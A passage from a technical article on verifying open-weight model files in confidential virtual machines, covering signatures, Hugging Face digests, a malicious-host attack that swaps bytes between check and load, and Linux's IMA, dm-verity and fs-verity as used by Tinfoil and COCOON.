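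A valid signature shows who signed a model, but not that it is the right model. NVIDIA's instructions use one public certificate for every model in its catalog. If a host replaces one NVIDIA model and its signature file with those of a smaller NVIDIA model, the check will still pass, because the signature is genuine and the files match the signed list. An older version of the same model would also pass. To rule out these substitutions, the checker needs a reference value for the particular model, such as a digest of the signed list. CoSAI suggests computing a root hash over the list so that other documents can refer to the model by one digest.

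### The digests that Hugging Face publishes

Most people who download an open-weight model never see a signature, but Hugging Face publishes a SHA-256 digest for each large file. The digest comes from the way its repositories store weights. Git handles large files poorly, so the repository replaces each weight file with a short text file that contains the real file's digest and length. Anyone can hash a downloaded shard with a standard command and compare the result with the digest on the file's web page.

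Git also gives every version of a repository an identifier that depends on all of its contents. Requesting a version by its identifier therefore fixes the digests of all its weight files. The identifier is weaker than the digests it covers, because Git still defaults to SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers published a collision in 2017. Repositories normally store small files, such as the configuration, directly in Git, where they have only a SHA-1 digest.

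These digests protect well against a broken download or a dishonest mirror site. They don't help if an intruder takes over the publisher's account, because the site will publish new digests for whatever weights the intruder uploads. OpenSSF has proposed that sites like Hugging Face sign each upload with the uploader's identity and show whether the signature is valid. This would tie a model to an account, but an intruder logged in to that account could presumably get a valid signature too.

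Hugging Face has added a newer storage system called Xet, which divides files into chunks of about 64 KB. Xet chooses the boundaries between chunks from the data itself, so a byte inserted near the start of a file changes only the chunks around it. Hugging Face's *MDB Shard File Format Specification* describes the records from which a program can rebuild a file out of its chunks. (It calls these records shards, but they contain no weights.)

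Xet, which is designed to avoid storing and sending the same data twice, identifies a file by the root of a Merkle tree of BLAKE3 digests. It hashes chunks and inner nodes with different keys, so nobody can pass off one as the other. A user cannot compare the root with the file's SHA-256 digest. After a download, the weights are in an ordinary file, and an inference server that opens it does not check the chunks again.

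### When the second read returns different bytes

Suppose a confidential virtual machine with 300 GB of memory free for the page cache is about to serve Kimi K2, which is 554 GB. Whoever controls the host also controls the disk and wants to replace some of the weights. The model-signing tool checks the files before they are loaded.

1. The tool reads the files in order, 1 MB at a time, and the host returns the genuine bytes. As memory fills up, Linux drops data it has already read. By the end, roughly the last 300 GB are still in the page cache.
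2. The digests match the signed list, and the tool reports success and exits. It has kept the digests but none of the weights.
3. The inference server opens the same files and starts at the beginning. The first 254 GB are no longer in memory, so Linux requests them from the disk again. This time the host returns altered bytes.
4. The new data pushes more of the old data out of the page cache, so many of the later reads go to the disk as well.

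A virtual machine's host can return the correct data when the server checks the files and different data when it loads them. The signature is valid and the digests were correct, but the server has loaded weights that nobody checked. To do this, the host only needs to count how often the virtual machine has read each block. Locking the files or watching their modification times does not help, because no program inside the virtual machine has changed anything.

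CoSAI tells verifiers to hash the files "as present on disk", ideally just before loading. This shortens the time in which an intruder on the same machine could replace a file. It doesn't help against a malicious host, which can return genuine bytes when the verifier reads the files and altered bytes when the server reads them, however short the interval. The Kubernetes add-on has the same weakness, because the checking container and the inference server open the files separately. Repeating the check every ten minutes doesn't help either, because once the server has loaded its weights, the host can return genuine bytes to every later check.

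Enough free memory to cache the whole model would make the attack harder but would not rule it out. Linux may still drop cached data when another program needs memory, and a loader that uses direct I/O reads the disk again even if the data is cached.

### A check inside the kernel with the same gap

Linux has included a file checker, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), since 2009. IMA hashes a file when a program opens or runs it, according to rules the administrator sets. It can record the digest in a log, protected by a security chip called a TPM, so that a remote party can inspect the log later. It can also compare the digest with a reference value stored alongside the file and refuse access if they differ. One built-in set of rules covers all programs and any file that the root user opens for reading, so it would cover the weights if the inference server ran as root. Otherwise,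 the administrator would have to add a rule.

IMA has to hash the whole file before the program can continue. At 1.6 GB/s, the SHA-256 speed of one server core, opening a 17 GB shard of Kimi K3 would take about 11 seconds, and opening all the shards in turn would take about 16 minutes. Even so, IMA and the program read the file separately.

Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture* that a malicious disk can exploit this. With about 30 lines of code, they modified QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, so that its virtual disk returned a file's genuine bytes on the first read and altered bytes after that. They gave the virtual machine 512 MiB of memory and set IMA inside it to block any file whose digest was wrong. The test program contained a large array of zeros and reported any values that had changed.

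IMA approved a program larger than the machine's memory, and the disk then replaced 201,202 of the array's 201,216 memory pages. A 1 MiB program run immediately after the check was safe because it was still in the page cache, so Linux did not read it from the disk again.

Bohling and colleagues also tested programs that would fit in memory. Each program waited two minutes while another process used some of the memory. With a 256 MiB program, the disk replaced about 12% of the array when the other process took 1 MiB, 48% when it took 128 MiB, and all of it when it took 384 MiB. These percentages won't carry over to a large server, where the operating system takes up a much smaller share of memory, but they show that even a file half the size of memory can fail to stay in memory.

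The last experiment is the most relevant to a model server, which may restart many times. Bohling and colleagues ran the 1 MiB program once, emptied the page cache and ran it again. The disk supplied an altered program the second time, but IMA did not hash it, because IMA rehashes a file only when it detects a change and it had detected none. An inference server that restarts after a crash would be exposed in the same way, even on a machine with plenty of memory.

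Bohling and colleagues acknowledge that the original design of IMA did not cover malicious disks. In their scenario, the attacker has to replace a drive or its firmware, which takes some effort. A cloud host attacking a confidential virtual machine doesn't need to do this, because it already runs the software that provides the virtual disk. It could carry out the attack with the modified QEMU that served as a simulation in 2020.

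Bohling and colleagues discuss several defenses. Authenticated disk encryption would stop the host from constructing altered data that the machine accepts. Ordinary disk encryption usually lacks authentication, so the host could still garble blocks, although it couldn't choose the result. Linux could also reread random blocks to see whether they have changed. If it rechecks a fraction *p* of the blocks and the host has altered *k* of them, the host escapes notice with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If Linux rechecks 1% of the blocks, a host that alters ten escapes notice about 90% of the time, and a chat template can fit in one block. They also recommend looking at dm-verity and fs-verity, which verify data each time it comes from the disk. IMA can now use fs-verity's digests in place of its own.

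### Reading once into protected memory

The gap disappears if the server reads each byte from the disk only once. A loader can read a file into a buffer in the virtual machine's protected memory, hash the buffer, compare the digest with the reference value, and copy the weights to the GPU from that same buffer. The host cannot write to protected memory, so any changes it makes to the disk after the read cannot affect the loaded weights.

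Devices usually cannot write to protected memory directly, so data from the disk first arrives in a buffer that the host can also access, and Linux copies it from there into protected memory. The loader must hash the protected copy. It must also keep Linux from swapping that copy out to disk, because the host would then supply the data again when Linux read it back. The loader must read everything from the protected copy, including the list of tensors at the start of each weight file, and never reopen the original file.

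An operator can do all this without writing a new loader by copying the model into a file system that exists only in memory (tmpfs in Linux). The model-signing tool checks that copy, and an unmodified server then loads it. But the machine needs enough memory to hold the whole model. A custom loader can process the model in pieces and reuse its buffers, which takes far less memory.

The table compares these methods for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights. It assumes storage that delivers 10 GB/s, 16 cores that each hash 1.6 GB/s, and a 15 GB/s transfer rate to the GPUs. Loading without any check would take 156 seconds.

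| Method | Memory for buffers | Time | Can the disk change the weights after the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the files on disk, then load them | Very little | 312 s | Yes |
| Copy the model to memory, hash the copy, load the copy | 1.56 TB | 320 s | No |
| Read, hash and load file by file | About 120 GB | 166 s | No |
| Read, hash and load in 1 GB shards | About 7 GB | 157 s | No |

The piece-by-piece methods need several buffers because one core hashes more slowly than the storage delivers data. About seven pieces are in progress at any time, and if each piece is a whole file, it takes up 17 GB. Using whole files also takes longer at the end, because one core still has to hash most of the last file after the storage has delivered it.

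OMS lists with 1 GB shards already contain the digests that the fastest method needs, so a publisher would only have to choose that option when signing. Changing the loader is harder. The model-signing tool returns only a result, not the data it hashed, so the inference server would have to do the hashing itself. The loader also has to reassemble tensors that cross the boundary between two shards. Some weights will reach the GPU before the loader has checked the rest, so the server must not answer requests until the last digest has matched.

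## How does dm-verity check every read of a weight image?

The Linux feature dm-verity makes the kernel check the weights every time it reads them from disk, which closes the gap between check and use without changing the loader. It belongs to the device mapper, the part of the kernel that builds virtual disks on top of real ones. The operator packs the model into a disk image, builds a Merkle tree over it and gives the kernel the root hash. The kernel then provides a virtual disk that returns only data matching that root, and the inference server reads the model files from it like any other disk.

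Chromium OS developers wrote the first version of dm-verity in 2011, and Patocka (2012) based the Linux driver, *dm-verity-target.c*, on it. Android has used dm-verity since 2013 to check a phone's system software. Tinfoil applied it to model weights because, like an operating system image, they are large and don't need to change while in use.

### A layer beneath the file system

A file system records which disk blocks belong to which file. When a program reads part of a file, the file system turns the request into block numbers and passes them to the disk. dm-verity sits between the file system and the disk and handles only numbered blocks, with no information about files.

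The check covers everything in the image, including the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template and the file names. A host cannot add an adapter to the model's directory or remove a shard undetected, because either change would alter the blocks that hold the directory. The driver also rejects all writes, since a write would leave the hash tree out of date.

### Following one read

Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives the settings for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with a 62.6 GB image. Suppose vLLM is loading this model and needs 32 blocks (128 KiB) of a weight file, none of them in the page cache.

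dm-verity passes the request on to the real disk and also starts to fetch the hash blocks it will need. By default it reads the lowest level of the tree in runs of 64 hash blocks. One run covers 32 MiB of weights, so a server that reads from front to back should seldom have to wait for a digest.

Once the data is in memory, dm-verity finds the expected digest of each block in the lowest level of the tree. The kernel keeps recently used hash blocks in memory, each with a mark that shows whether it has passed a check. If the hash block has its mark, dm-verity uses the digest immediately. Otherwise it starts from the root hash and works down, checking each unmarked hash block against the digest in the level above. (fs-verity goes up from the bottom instead, with much the same saving.)

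dm-verity then hashes the data block and compares the result with the expected digest. If all 32 blocks match, the kernel completes the request and the server gets its data. In a confidential virtual machine, dm-verity hashes the copy in protected memory, which the host cannot alter.

If a block doesn't match, dm-verity reads it again into a separate buffer and rehashes it. If that also fails, dm-verity logs the block's number, marks the disk as corrupted and returns an I/O error, so the server never receives the altered bytes. A server that has memory-mapped the file makes no read call that could return an error, so Linux normally kills it with a signal instead.

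Because dm-verity checks every read, it catches a disk that returns genuine bytes to a checking program and altered bytes to the loader. The loader's read goes through the same check as the checking program's, and the load fails at the first altered block.

### The device table and the root hash

A boot script sets up the virtual disk by passing the kernel a line of parameters called the device table. For Gemma 4 31B, Tinfoil's published settings produce these values.

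| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1 | Puts the salt before the data when hashing |
| Data device | The disk with the model image | Supplies the data blocks |
| Hash device | The same disk | Supplies the tree |
| Block sizes | 4,096 bytes for data and for hashes | Set the unit of checking |
| Number of data blocks | 15,277,999 | Fixes the length of the data and the depth of the tree |
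| Start of the tree | Block 15,278,000 | Locates the top hash block |
| Hash function | SHA-256 | |
| Root hash | 32 bytes, beginning 0900ca6b | Gives the reference value for the whole image |
| Salt | SHA-256 of the model's name and commit | Goes into every hash |

The salt is a fixed string that dm-verity hashes along with each block. Here it adds no hashing steps, because SHA-256's last step for a 4,096-byte block would otherwise process only padding, and the 32-byte salt fits there.

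The number of blocks has to be right because a root hash alone does not fix the length of the data. The block just before the tree can hold a header with all these parameters, but the kernel never reads the header, and the host could change it because the host controls the disk. According to the Linux kernel documentation, other software is responsible for verifying the header, or the parameters can go on a verified kernel command line instead. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) ignores the header and derives the length and salt from values that the attestation covers.

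The root hash needs the most protection because nothing else on the disk can be used to verify it. Anyone can build a valid hash tree over any set of weights, so if the boot script took the root hash from the disk, a host could replace the weights, the tree and the root hash together, and every read would still pass the check.

The kernel can also require a signature on the root hash and check that signature against its built-in keys. As with signed model files, the host could still substitute another image signed with the same key. Including the root hash in the launch measurement limits the host to one image.

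### Options that weaken the check

Several options change what dm-verity does after a mismatch. It can restart or halt the machine instead of returning an error. It can also try to repair the block using error-correcting data the operator stored beforehand, then check the repaired block against its digest. With `ignore_corruption`, it logs the mismatch but still returns the altered data. This option doesn't change the root hash, so an attestation has to cover the options, or the code that sets them, as well as the root hash.

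With the option `check_at_most_once`, dm-verity keeps one bit for every data block, sets it when the block first passes, and never hashes that block again. The bits take up about 17 MB for Kimi K2. The driver allows at most 2<sup>31</sup> − 1 blocks, or 8.8 TB, so even Kimi K3 would fit. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the option is meant for systems short of memory or processor power and detects only offline tampering. It therefore misses any change made to a block after the machine first reads it.

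That may be acceptable for a phone, where the main worry is someone altering the storage while the phone is off, but it is a poor choice for a model server on an untrusted host. A first load normally reads each block once, so the option saves no hashing. It saves time only when the server reloads its weights, perhaps after a crash, and by then the host can return altered data for blocks that have already passed. Bohling and colleagues' malicious disk exploited the same weakness in IMA when they ran a program a second time. Tinfoil states that its machines verify every disk read, which would rule the option out.

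### Cached data and direct I/O

dm-verity checks reads from the disk, and a read from the page cache never gets that far. A user once reported on the device mapper's mailing list that after corrupting a test disk, some reads gave no error. Patocka replied that the data was probably coming from the cache and suggested reading with direct I/O. The behavior is harmless in a confidential virtual machine. The cached copy passed the check when it came in, and the host cannot write to the memory that holds it. If Linux drops the copy, the next read is a disk read and dm-verity checks it.

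Direct I/O bypasses the page cache but not dm-verity, which is below the cache, so a loader that uses direct I/O gets the same protection. However, dm-verity hashes a block again each time the loader reads it. The driver requires the program's buffers to line up with 4,096-byte blocks. Tensors rarely start on a block boundary, so the loader has to read the whole blocks that contain them.

With direct I/O, data goes from the disk straight into the program's own buffer, and dm-verity hashes it there. The program can write to that buffer during hashing. When a program read several blocks into the same buffer at once, dm-verity reported an error even though the disk was intact, because one block had overwritten another before the hash finished. Patocka (2024) fixed this in *dm-integrity, dm-verity and dm-crypt recheck patches*. If a block's hash doesn't match, dm-verity now reads the block again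 into a kernel buffer that no program can modify, and the kernel copies it to the program only if the digest is right.

A program could still change its buffer just after a successful check. A malicious host cannot exploit this because it cannot write to the program's memory. A malicious inference server could, but it could also alter the weights at any later time.

### How Modelwrap packs a model

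Tinfoil's tool Modelwrap turns a model from Hugging Face into an image for dm-verity. The user names the model and a commit, which identifies one exact version of the repository. Modelwrap downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums and puts them into a standard directory layout. It then writes them into an image that uses EROFS, a read-only Linux file system. The standard tool veritysetup builds the hash tree and computes the root hash. Modelwrap appends the tree to the image and writes a short reference containing the root hash, the tree's position and an identifier.

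The image has to be reproducible, meaning that anyone who packs the same commit gets the same bytes. Otherwise an outsider could not recompute the root hash. Even with identical weights, a different file order, a different timestamp or a newer version of the EROFS tools could change the image and its root hash. Modelwrap therefore runs inside a container image pinned by its digest, with exact versions of the packing tools from a dated Debian archive. Tinfoil also numbers its packing rules, so users can still reproduce an old image after the rules change by asking for the old number.

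A company with private weights can pack a local directory into an image, encrypt it, and give the key only to a machine whose attestation it has verified. Modelwrap encrypts with AES-XTS, which does not detect changes to the data, but dm-verity checks the data after decryption and detects them.

### From the root hash to the attestation

According to Tinfoil's documentation, the configuration file `tinfoil-config.yml` contains the root hash, and the kernel command line contains that file's SHA-256 digest. The launch measurement covers the command line, so changing the root hash in the file would require a new digest and change the measurement. During startup, the boot code checks the file against the digest and then sets up dm-verity with the root hash from the file.

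An attacker who changed one weight would need a new root hash to pass the check. The new hash would change the configuration file, then the command line, and finally the measurement, which the processor signs.

The configuration file also fixes the digest of the inference server's container and the command that starts the server. A provider that shortened the context window by adding a setting to that command would change the measurement.

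### How an outside user checks the model

The user has to check that the machine started with a particular configuration and that the root hash in that configuration belongs to the right model. Tinfoil's client software does the first check by verifying the attestation. GitHub's build service computes the reference values for each release, and Tinfoil publishes them in Sigstore's public log. Tinfoil notes that the log proves which program GitHub built, but not that the program matches the published source code. An auditor can check that match by rebuilding the virtual machine image, which is also reproducible.

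The second part takes more effort. The public configuration lists the model's repository, its commit and the root hash. A user can run Modelwrap on that commit and compare the result with the published root hash, which for Kimi K2 means downloading and packing 554 GB. The result for a given commit and set of rules is always the same, so not every customer needs to repeat this, and most will presumably rely on someone else's check.

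Ordinary API customers also depend on a router between them and the models. Their software verifies the router, and the router verifies each model server against the latest release in that model's repository. The list that assigns a repository to each model is part of the router's measured program. But Tinfoil could publish a release with different weights in the same repository, and the router would accept it without any change to the router's measurement. The public log would show the change, and the router reports which release each model is using, so a customer who looked would find out. Customers can also set their software to accept only one release by using a pinning feature, which Tinfoil still labels as beta.

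### What Modelwrap costs

Tinfoil measured the added storage and build time for three models. The tree added about 0.8% to the size of each image, as expected with 4,096-byte blocks. Building the image took 5 seconds for Gemma 3 270M (549 MB), 4 minutes 5 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB) and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 GB), a rate of about 0.7 GB/s for the two larger models. The operator builds the image once for each version of a model.

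dm-verity slows every cold start. When Tinfoil read all of a model's files with nothing in the page cache, the reads took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without. Tinfoil describes the storage only as fast NVMe, the usual type of solid-state drive in servers. At the 10 GB/s assumed earlier, reading Kimi K2 would take 55 seconds without dm-verity and 100 seconds with it. Hashing the files on 16 cores and then loading them without dm-verity would take 111 seconds in total, so dm-verity would be slightly faster as well as safer.

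With 16 cores, an ideal check during loading would add almost no time, so dm-verity evidently falls well short of that. The driver's design may explain why. A single core hashes all the blocks in each completed read request in sequence, so several cores can work at once only if several requests are in progress. A loader that reads one file through one thread may not issue enough requests. If so, reading several files in parallel should reduce the slowdown.

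Linux 6.19 includes the faster hashing that Biggers added to dm-verity, and in June 2026 Tinfoil was planning to adopt it. If Tinfoil's reads sped up by the full 35% that Biggers measured, the slowdown would drop from 80% to about 33%, and Kimi K2 would take 74 seconds in the same example.

Tinfoil's test covers only reading the files. A real load also copies the weights to the GPU, and where copying is slower than the verified reads, the check adds little to the load time. After the load, dm-verity doesn't affect the model's speed because the server no longer reads the disk.

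### Limits of a fixed image

dm-verity needs a finished image, so a server cannot use it on files that it has just downloaded into an ordinary directory. Every change to the model, however small, means a new image. Suppose a publisher corrects one line in Kimi K2's chat template. Modelwrap downloads only the changed file, but the new commit leads to a new root hash, a new configuration and a new release, and the operator has to start the machine again. In principle, a Merkle tree needs only a few new digests after such a change. Modelwrap cannot take advantage of this, because it derives the salt from the commit. A new commit changes the salt, and with it every digest in the tree.

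dm-verity also checks each block only when the server reads it, so a damaged image can mount normally and then cause the load to fail after 500 GB. An attestation made before the load finishes shows that the machine will reject wrong weights, but not that the right ones are there. To find damage earlier, an operator can check the whole image with veritysetup before loading, which means reading it twice.

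dm-verity's protection ends when the kernel hands the data to the server. It doesn't cover weights that the server gets from another disk or over the network, and it cannot detect a loader that corrupts a tensor while rearranging it or sending it to the GPU. Tinfoil regards it as an advantage that vLLM runs unmodified, since nobody has to review a special version. But the user still has to trust vLLM to load the files named in its start command and nothing else.

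### COCOON's approach

COCOON, a decentralized network for AI inference on the TON blockchain, also keeps its models on disks protected by dm-verity. Its workers run in confidential virtual machines based on Intel TDX. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* explains that several workers on one host can share one read-only copy of a model. Its *Deployment and Testing* identifies each model by its name, commit and root hash together, and COCOON tells users how to rebuild a model image and compare the result with the published name.

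The main difference is in how the root hash reaches the customer. According to COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images*, the hardware records the root hash of the operating system's disk as part of the measured command line. The startup code then adds a digest of the worker's fixed configuration to a register that TDX provides for measurements after launch. A second set of parameters, the runtime variables, is not measured because it changes often, and COCOON argues that it cannot affect security or correctness. The model's root hash reaches the worker as one of these variables.

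If the root hash arrives only that way, two workers with identical measurements can serve different models. The customer then relies on the worker's program, which the attestation covers, to report the same root hash it gave to dm-verity. This can be secure, and it lets one set of reference values work for every model. But the customer, or someone the customer trusts, has to read the program to confirm that the two hashes always match. With Tinfoil's method, a different model always gives a different measurement.

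COCOON publishes the permitted model hashes in a contract on the blockchain, where anyone can read them. According to COCOON, its team currently manages the contract, and the network's members are to take it over later. Until then, a customer who accepts any model on the list trusts the team's choice of weights.

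## When does fs-verity serve better than dm-verity?

fs-verity applies the same kind of check as dm-verity to single files. The files stay on an ordinary writable file system, next to others that have no protection, so an operator can download a new model, protect it and delete an old one without building an image. But fs-verity covers only the contents of each protected file. It doesn't cover file names or the list of files in a directory, so something else has to make sure that the server opens the right ones.

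According to the Linux kernel documentation, the ext4 and f2fs file systems have supported fs-verity since Linux 5.4, and btrfs has since 5.15. On ext4, the operator must first turn on a feature flag for the whole file system, and kernels that don't support the flag are then limited to mounting it read-only.

### Enabling it on a weight file

Suppose a server has downloaded one of Kimi K3's 17 GB shards to an ext4 disk. To enable fs-verity on the file, a program opens it for reading and asks the kernel to turn the feature on, specifying the hash function, the block size and, optionally, a salt and a signature. The request fails if any process has the file open for writing, and no process can open it for writing while the request runs. Otherwise, a process could change data that the kernel had already hashed.

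The kernel reads the whole file, builds the Merkle tree and stores it with the file. ext4 and f2fs put the tree past the end of the file, where programs can't see it. The tree for this shard takes up about 134 MB. The kernel uses one core per file, so hashing the shard takes about 11 seconds at 1.6 GB/s. A program can enable several files at once, so with 16 cores and storage that delivers 10 GB/s, all of K3 would take a little over two and a half minutes. If someone kills the program partway through, the file stays as it was.

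Once fs-verity is enabled on a file, the file is permanently read-only, even for root, although its owner can still rename or delete it. Copying the file produces an unprotected one, because copying doesn't include the hash tree. A script that moves weights between servers therefore has to enable fs-verity again at the destination.

### What goes into the digest

A program can now ask the kernel for the file's digest. This takes the same short time for a 17 GB shard as for a 35 MB adapter, because the kernel computes the digest from a 256-byte record called the descriptor, without reading the data. With the usual settings, the shard's descriptor contains these values.

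| Field | Bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 1 |
| Hash function | 1 | The code for SHA-256 |
| Block size | 1 | 12, because blocks have 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 bytes |
| Salt length | 1 | 0 |
| Reserved | 4 | Zeros |
| File size | 8 | 17,000,000,000 |
| Root hash | 64 | The 32-byte root hash, then zeros |
| Salt | 32 | Zeros |
| Reserved | 144 | Zeros |

A correct digest shows which data the kernel will accept, but not whether the data on the disk is intact. A disk could hold the right descriptor and 17 GB of corrupt data, and the mismatch would appear only when the server read the first block.

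The digest is a hash of these 256 bytes, so it never equals the SHA-256 digest that Hugging Face publishes for the same file. The fsverity-utils package can compute the reference fs-verity digest from a verified download.

An fs-verity digest is easier to reproduce than the root hash of a dm-verity image, because it depends only on the file's contents and the settings in the descriptor, not on file order or timestamps. The digest is the same on every file system that supports fs-verity. It stays the same even if ext4 encrypts the file differently on each machine, because the kernel hashes the decrypted data.

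### The check in the page cache

dm-verity works beneath the file system, whereas fs-verity checks data as the file system brings it into the page cache. When an inference server first touches part of a memory-mapped weight file, Linux sets aside pages for that part and fetches the data. It keeps the pages locked and marked as not yet valid while it hashes each block and compares the result with the tree. Programs can see the pages only after the check succeeds.

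Memory-mapped reads and ordinary reads both get their data from these pages, so the check covers both. This matters for vLLM, which maps its weight files by default. If the kernel checked data only when a program called the read function, it would miss mapped files, because programs access those as memory without calling that function.

When a block doesn't match its hash, Linux never marks its page as valid. An ordinary read returns an I/O error, and a program that has mapped the file receives a signal that normally kills it. If Linux drops a page and later rereads it, it checks the data again. A load would therefore fail on the disk that Bohling and colleagues built, which returned genuine bytes first and altered ones later.

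### Who compares the digest with a reference value?

As with dm-verity, an attacker who controls the disk can supply altered weights with a matching hash tree. The attacker can also replace a protected file with an ordinary one of the same name. The kernel will serve either file, because fs-verity by itself has no reference value. A trusted program has to read each file's digest, compare it with a reference value and reject any file that has no fs-verity digest.

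The program must enable fs-verity before it makes the comparison. If it checked the ordinary SHA-256 digest first, the kernel might have to read the file from disk again to build the tree, and a malicious host could return altered bytes for that second read. fs-verity would then protect the wrong weights. It is also best if no other program reads the file during the build. Linux could drop a page it had already hashed, and another program's read could then bring an unchecked version into the page cache, where it would remain.

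After comparing the digest, the checking program should keep the file open until the inference server has opened it too. The kernel reads the descriptor from the disk when a program opens the file, and may discard its copy once no program has the file open. If the checking program closes the file too early, the host can supply a different descriptor, tree and data when the server opens it. A custom loader can avoid the problem by requesting the digest through the same open file it reads the weights from.

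The kernel can also make the comparison. Its file checker, IMA, can log a file's fs-verity digest or require a valid signature on it. The operator stores that signature as an attribute of the file. For the 17 GB shard, IMA then gets the digest immediately instead of after 11 seconds, and fs-verity checks later reads that IMA would not. The administrator still has to write a rule that covers the weight files and requires fs-verity.

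Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), another kernel module, can allow files based on their fs-verity digest or a signature that fs-verity has verified. Its rules apply to operations such as running a program, but an inference server reads its weights as ordinary data. IPE can therefore help protect the server's program and libraries, but it won't stop the server from reading the wrong weights.

fs-verity's own support for signatures has a similar hole. The root user gives the kernel a set of certificates, and the kernel checks a file's signature whenever a program opens it. A system-wide setting makes the signature compulsory, but only for files that have fs-verity enabled, so an attacker can get around it by supplying an ordinary file. The kernel also accepts any of the certificates for any file and ignores their expiry dates. The Linux kernel documentation advises great care with this feature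 and suggests that an ordinary program could verify the signatures instead.

### What is awkward about weight files

When a program requests direct I/O on a file protected by fs-verity, the kernel reads the file through the page cache instead, because direct I/O would bypass the integrity check. The data is still correct, but the read makes an extra copy in main memory and may push other files out of the cache. dm-verity doesn't have this restriction, so it is better for loaders that rely on direct I/O for speed.

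Every server also has to build its own tree. The original design let a publisher ship a finished tree with a file, but the developers dropped this to simplify the kernel's interface. They reasoned that people usually install a file once and use it many times, which is true of a server that keeps a model on its own disk for months but less true of a rented machine that downloads 554 GB, loads it once and shuts down a few hours later. Such a machine hashes all the data to build the tree, and during the load it rehashes any data that has left the page cache.

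A program can read a file's hash tree out of the kernel and include it when creating a complete ext4 image to ship, but this gives up most of fs-verity's convenience. An operator who is willing to distribute images could use dm-verity instead, which would also protect the directories.

### Kernel changes in 2026

As of Linux 7.0, the kernel starts reading fs-verity hash blocks when it requests the data, instead of waiting until the data has arrived and needs checking (Biggers, 2026, *fsverity updates for 7.0*). The change should help large cold-cache reads, though Biggers gives no measurements. The same update fixed a bug that let btrfs shorten protected files.

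XFS, the default file system of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, is the most important one missing from the supported list. In May, Albershteyn (2026) posted the tenth version of a patch series to add it, *fs-verity support for XFS with post EOF merkle tree*. In June, Brauner (2026) submitted the part of that work that lies outside XFS for Linux 7.2, in *vfs iomap*. In late October, more preparatory patches were waiting in the *fsverity kernel development tree*, but not the XFS code itself. Until XFS supports fs-verity, operators whose servers use it need a separate volume for protected weights. The proposed XFS code has the same limit on direct I/O. A later round of the patches, which the automated kernel tester syzbot reproduces, makes XFS report direct I/O as unavailable on protected files, so a loader can check before trying it.

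The development tree also contains a patch that reports failed checks to Linux's file-notification system. A monitoring program could then raise an alarm about a damaged shard without searching the kernel's log.

Kernel Dispatch's *Linux kernel* (2026) reports that an October fix removed a race condition in which the kernel could use fs-verity's record of a file after freeing the memory that held it. Such bugs are a reason for an attestation to identify the exact kernel, since the kernel does all of fs-verity's checking.

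### A server that changes its models every week

A server might hold four models the size of GPT-OSS-120B, at 183 GB each. Every week, its operator might replace one model and add twenty 35 MB LoRA adapters.

With dm-verity, it makes sense to build a separate image for each model and each adapter. If one image held everything, any change would require a new 732 GB image, which would take about 17 minutes to build at the 0.7 GB/s that Tinfoil measured. This table compares separate dm-verity images with fs-verity, assuming each core hashes 1.6 GB/s.

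| | dm-verity, separate images | fs-verity |
|---|---|---|
| New 183 GB model | About 4 minutes to build, once for all servers | About 2 minutes on one core, on every server |
| New 35 MB adapter | A small image with its own virtual disk | About 0.02 seconds, as an ordinary file |
| Correction to a chat template | A new image of the whole model | One new small file |
| Reference values | One per image | One per file |
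| File names and directories | Protected | Not protected |
| Direct I/O | Works | Falls back to the page cache |

With fifty servers, fs-verity would use about 95 minutes of processor time in total for each new model, but the servers would work in parallel, each finishing in two minutes or less. The saving in routine work is probably more important, because the operator adds and deletes ordinary files, and correcting a template doesn't change the hash trees of the weight files.

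Both methods need a way to deliver new reference values to a running machine. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the launch measurement, which would mean restarting the server for every new adapter. The operator could instead include a public key and the checking program in the launch measurement, then send the server a signed list of digests each week. Remote customers would also need to know which list is in force, so the checking program should record the list's digest in a register included in the attestation, as COCOON does with its worker configuration. Each entry must pair a digest with a file name, or a host could swap two approved adapters and both would pass.

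The Linux kernel documentation recommends dm-verity for read-only file systems and fs-verity for files that are updated independently on a writable one. This is good advice for an operator who trusts the machine's storage and mainly wants to detect damaged files or an intruder's changes. If the host is malicious, dm-verity is safer for the large models. With fs-verity, the virtual machine's kernel parses unverified ext4 directories and other metadata from a disk that the host controls, and a bug in the ext4 code could let the host break into the virtual machine.

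The adapters may need neither fs-verity nor dm-verity, because a loader can read a 35 MB file into protected memory, hash it in about 20 milliseconds and use that same copy. fs-verity is most useful for files that are too large for this, change one at a time and are loaded many times on the same server by software that nobody wants to modify.

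## Can each tensor have its own digest?

Blocks and files divide a model's weights in ways that ignore the model's structure. A 4,096-byte block may hold the end of one tensor and the start of the next, and a 17 GB shard may hold thousands of tensors. Loaders work with tensors, so a separate digest for each tensor would be convenient. The most common weight format has no field for this, but some other formats do. Each digest also needs to cover the tensor's name and number type, because the same bytes under a different name or type make a different model.

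### The safetensors layout

Most open-weight models come as safetensors files. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle, Python's general way of saving objects, because loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. According to Hugging Face's *safetensors*, the first 8 bytes give the length of the JSON header that follows, and the rest of the file is the tensors' data.

The header has an entry for each tensor. For two matrices from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it would look like this, with shortened names:

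```
{"layers.10.k_proj": {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [1024, 5120],
                      "data_offsets": [0, 10485760]},
 "layers.10.v_proj": {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [1024, 5120],
                      "data_offsets": [10485760, 20971520]}}
```

BF16 stores each number in two bytes, so each matrix takes 1,024 × 5,120 × 2 = 10,485,760 bytes. The offsets count from the start of the data and give the tensor's first byte and the byte just after its last. A program can therefore read the header and then fetch only the tensors it needs. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, an older large model, onto eight GPUs from 10 minutes to 45 seconds.

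The safetensors format allows no gaps in the data and no overlaps between tensors, so hashing each tensor separately would cover every byte after the header. It also forbids two entries with the same name, although Hugging Face warns that some parsers may not enforce this.

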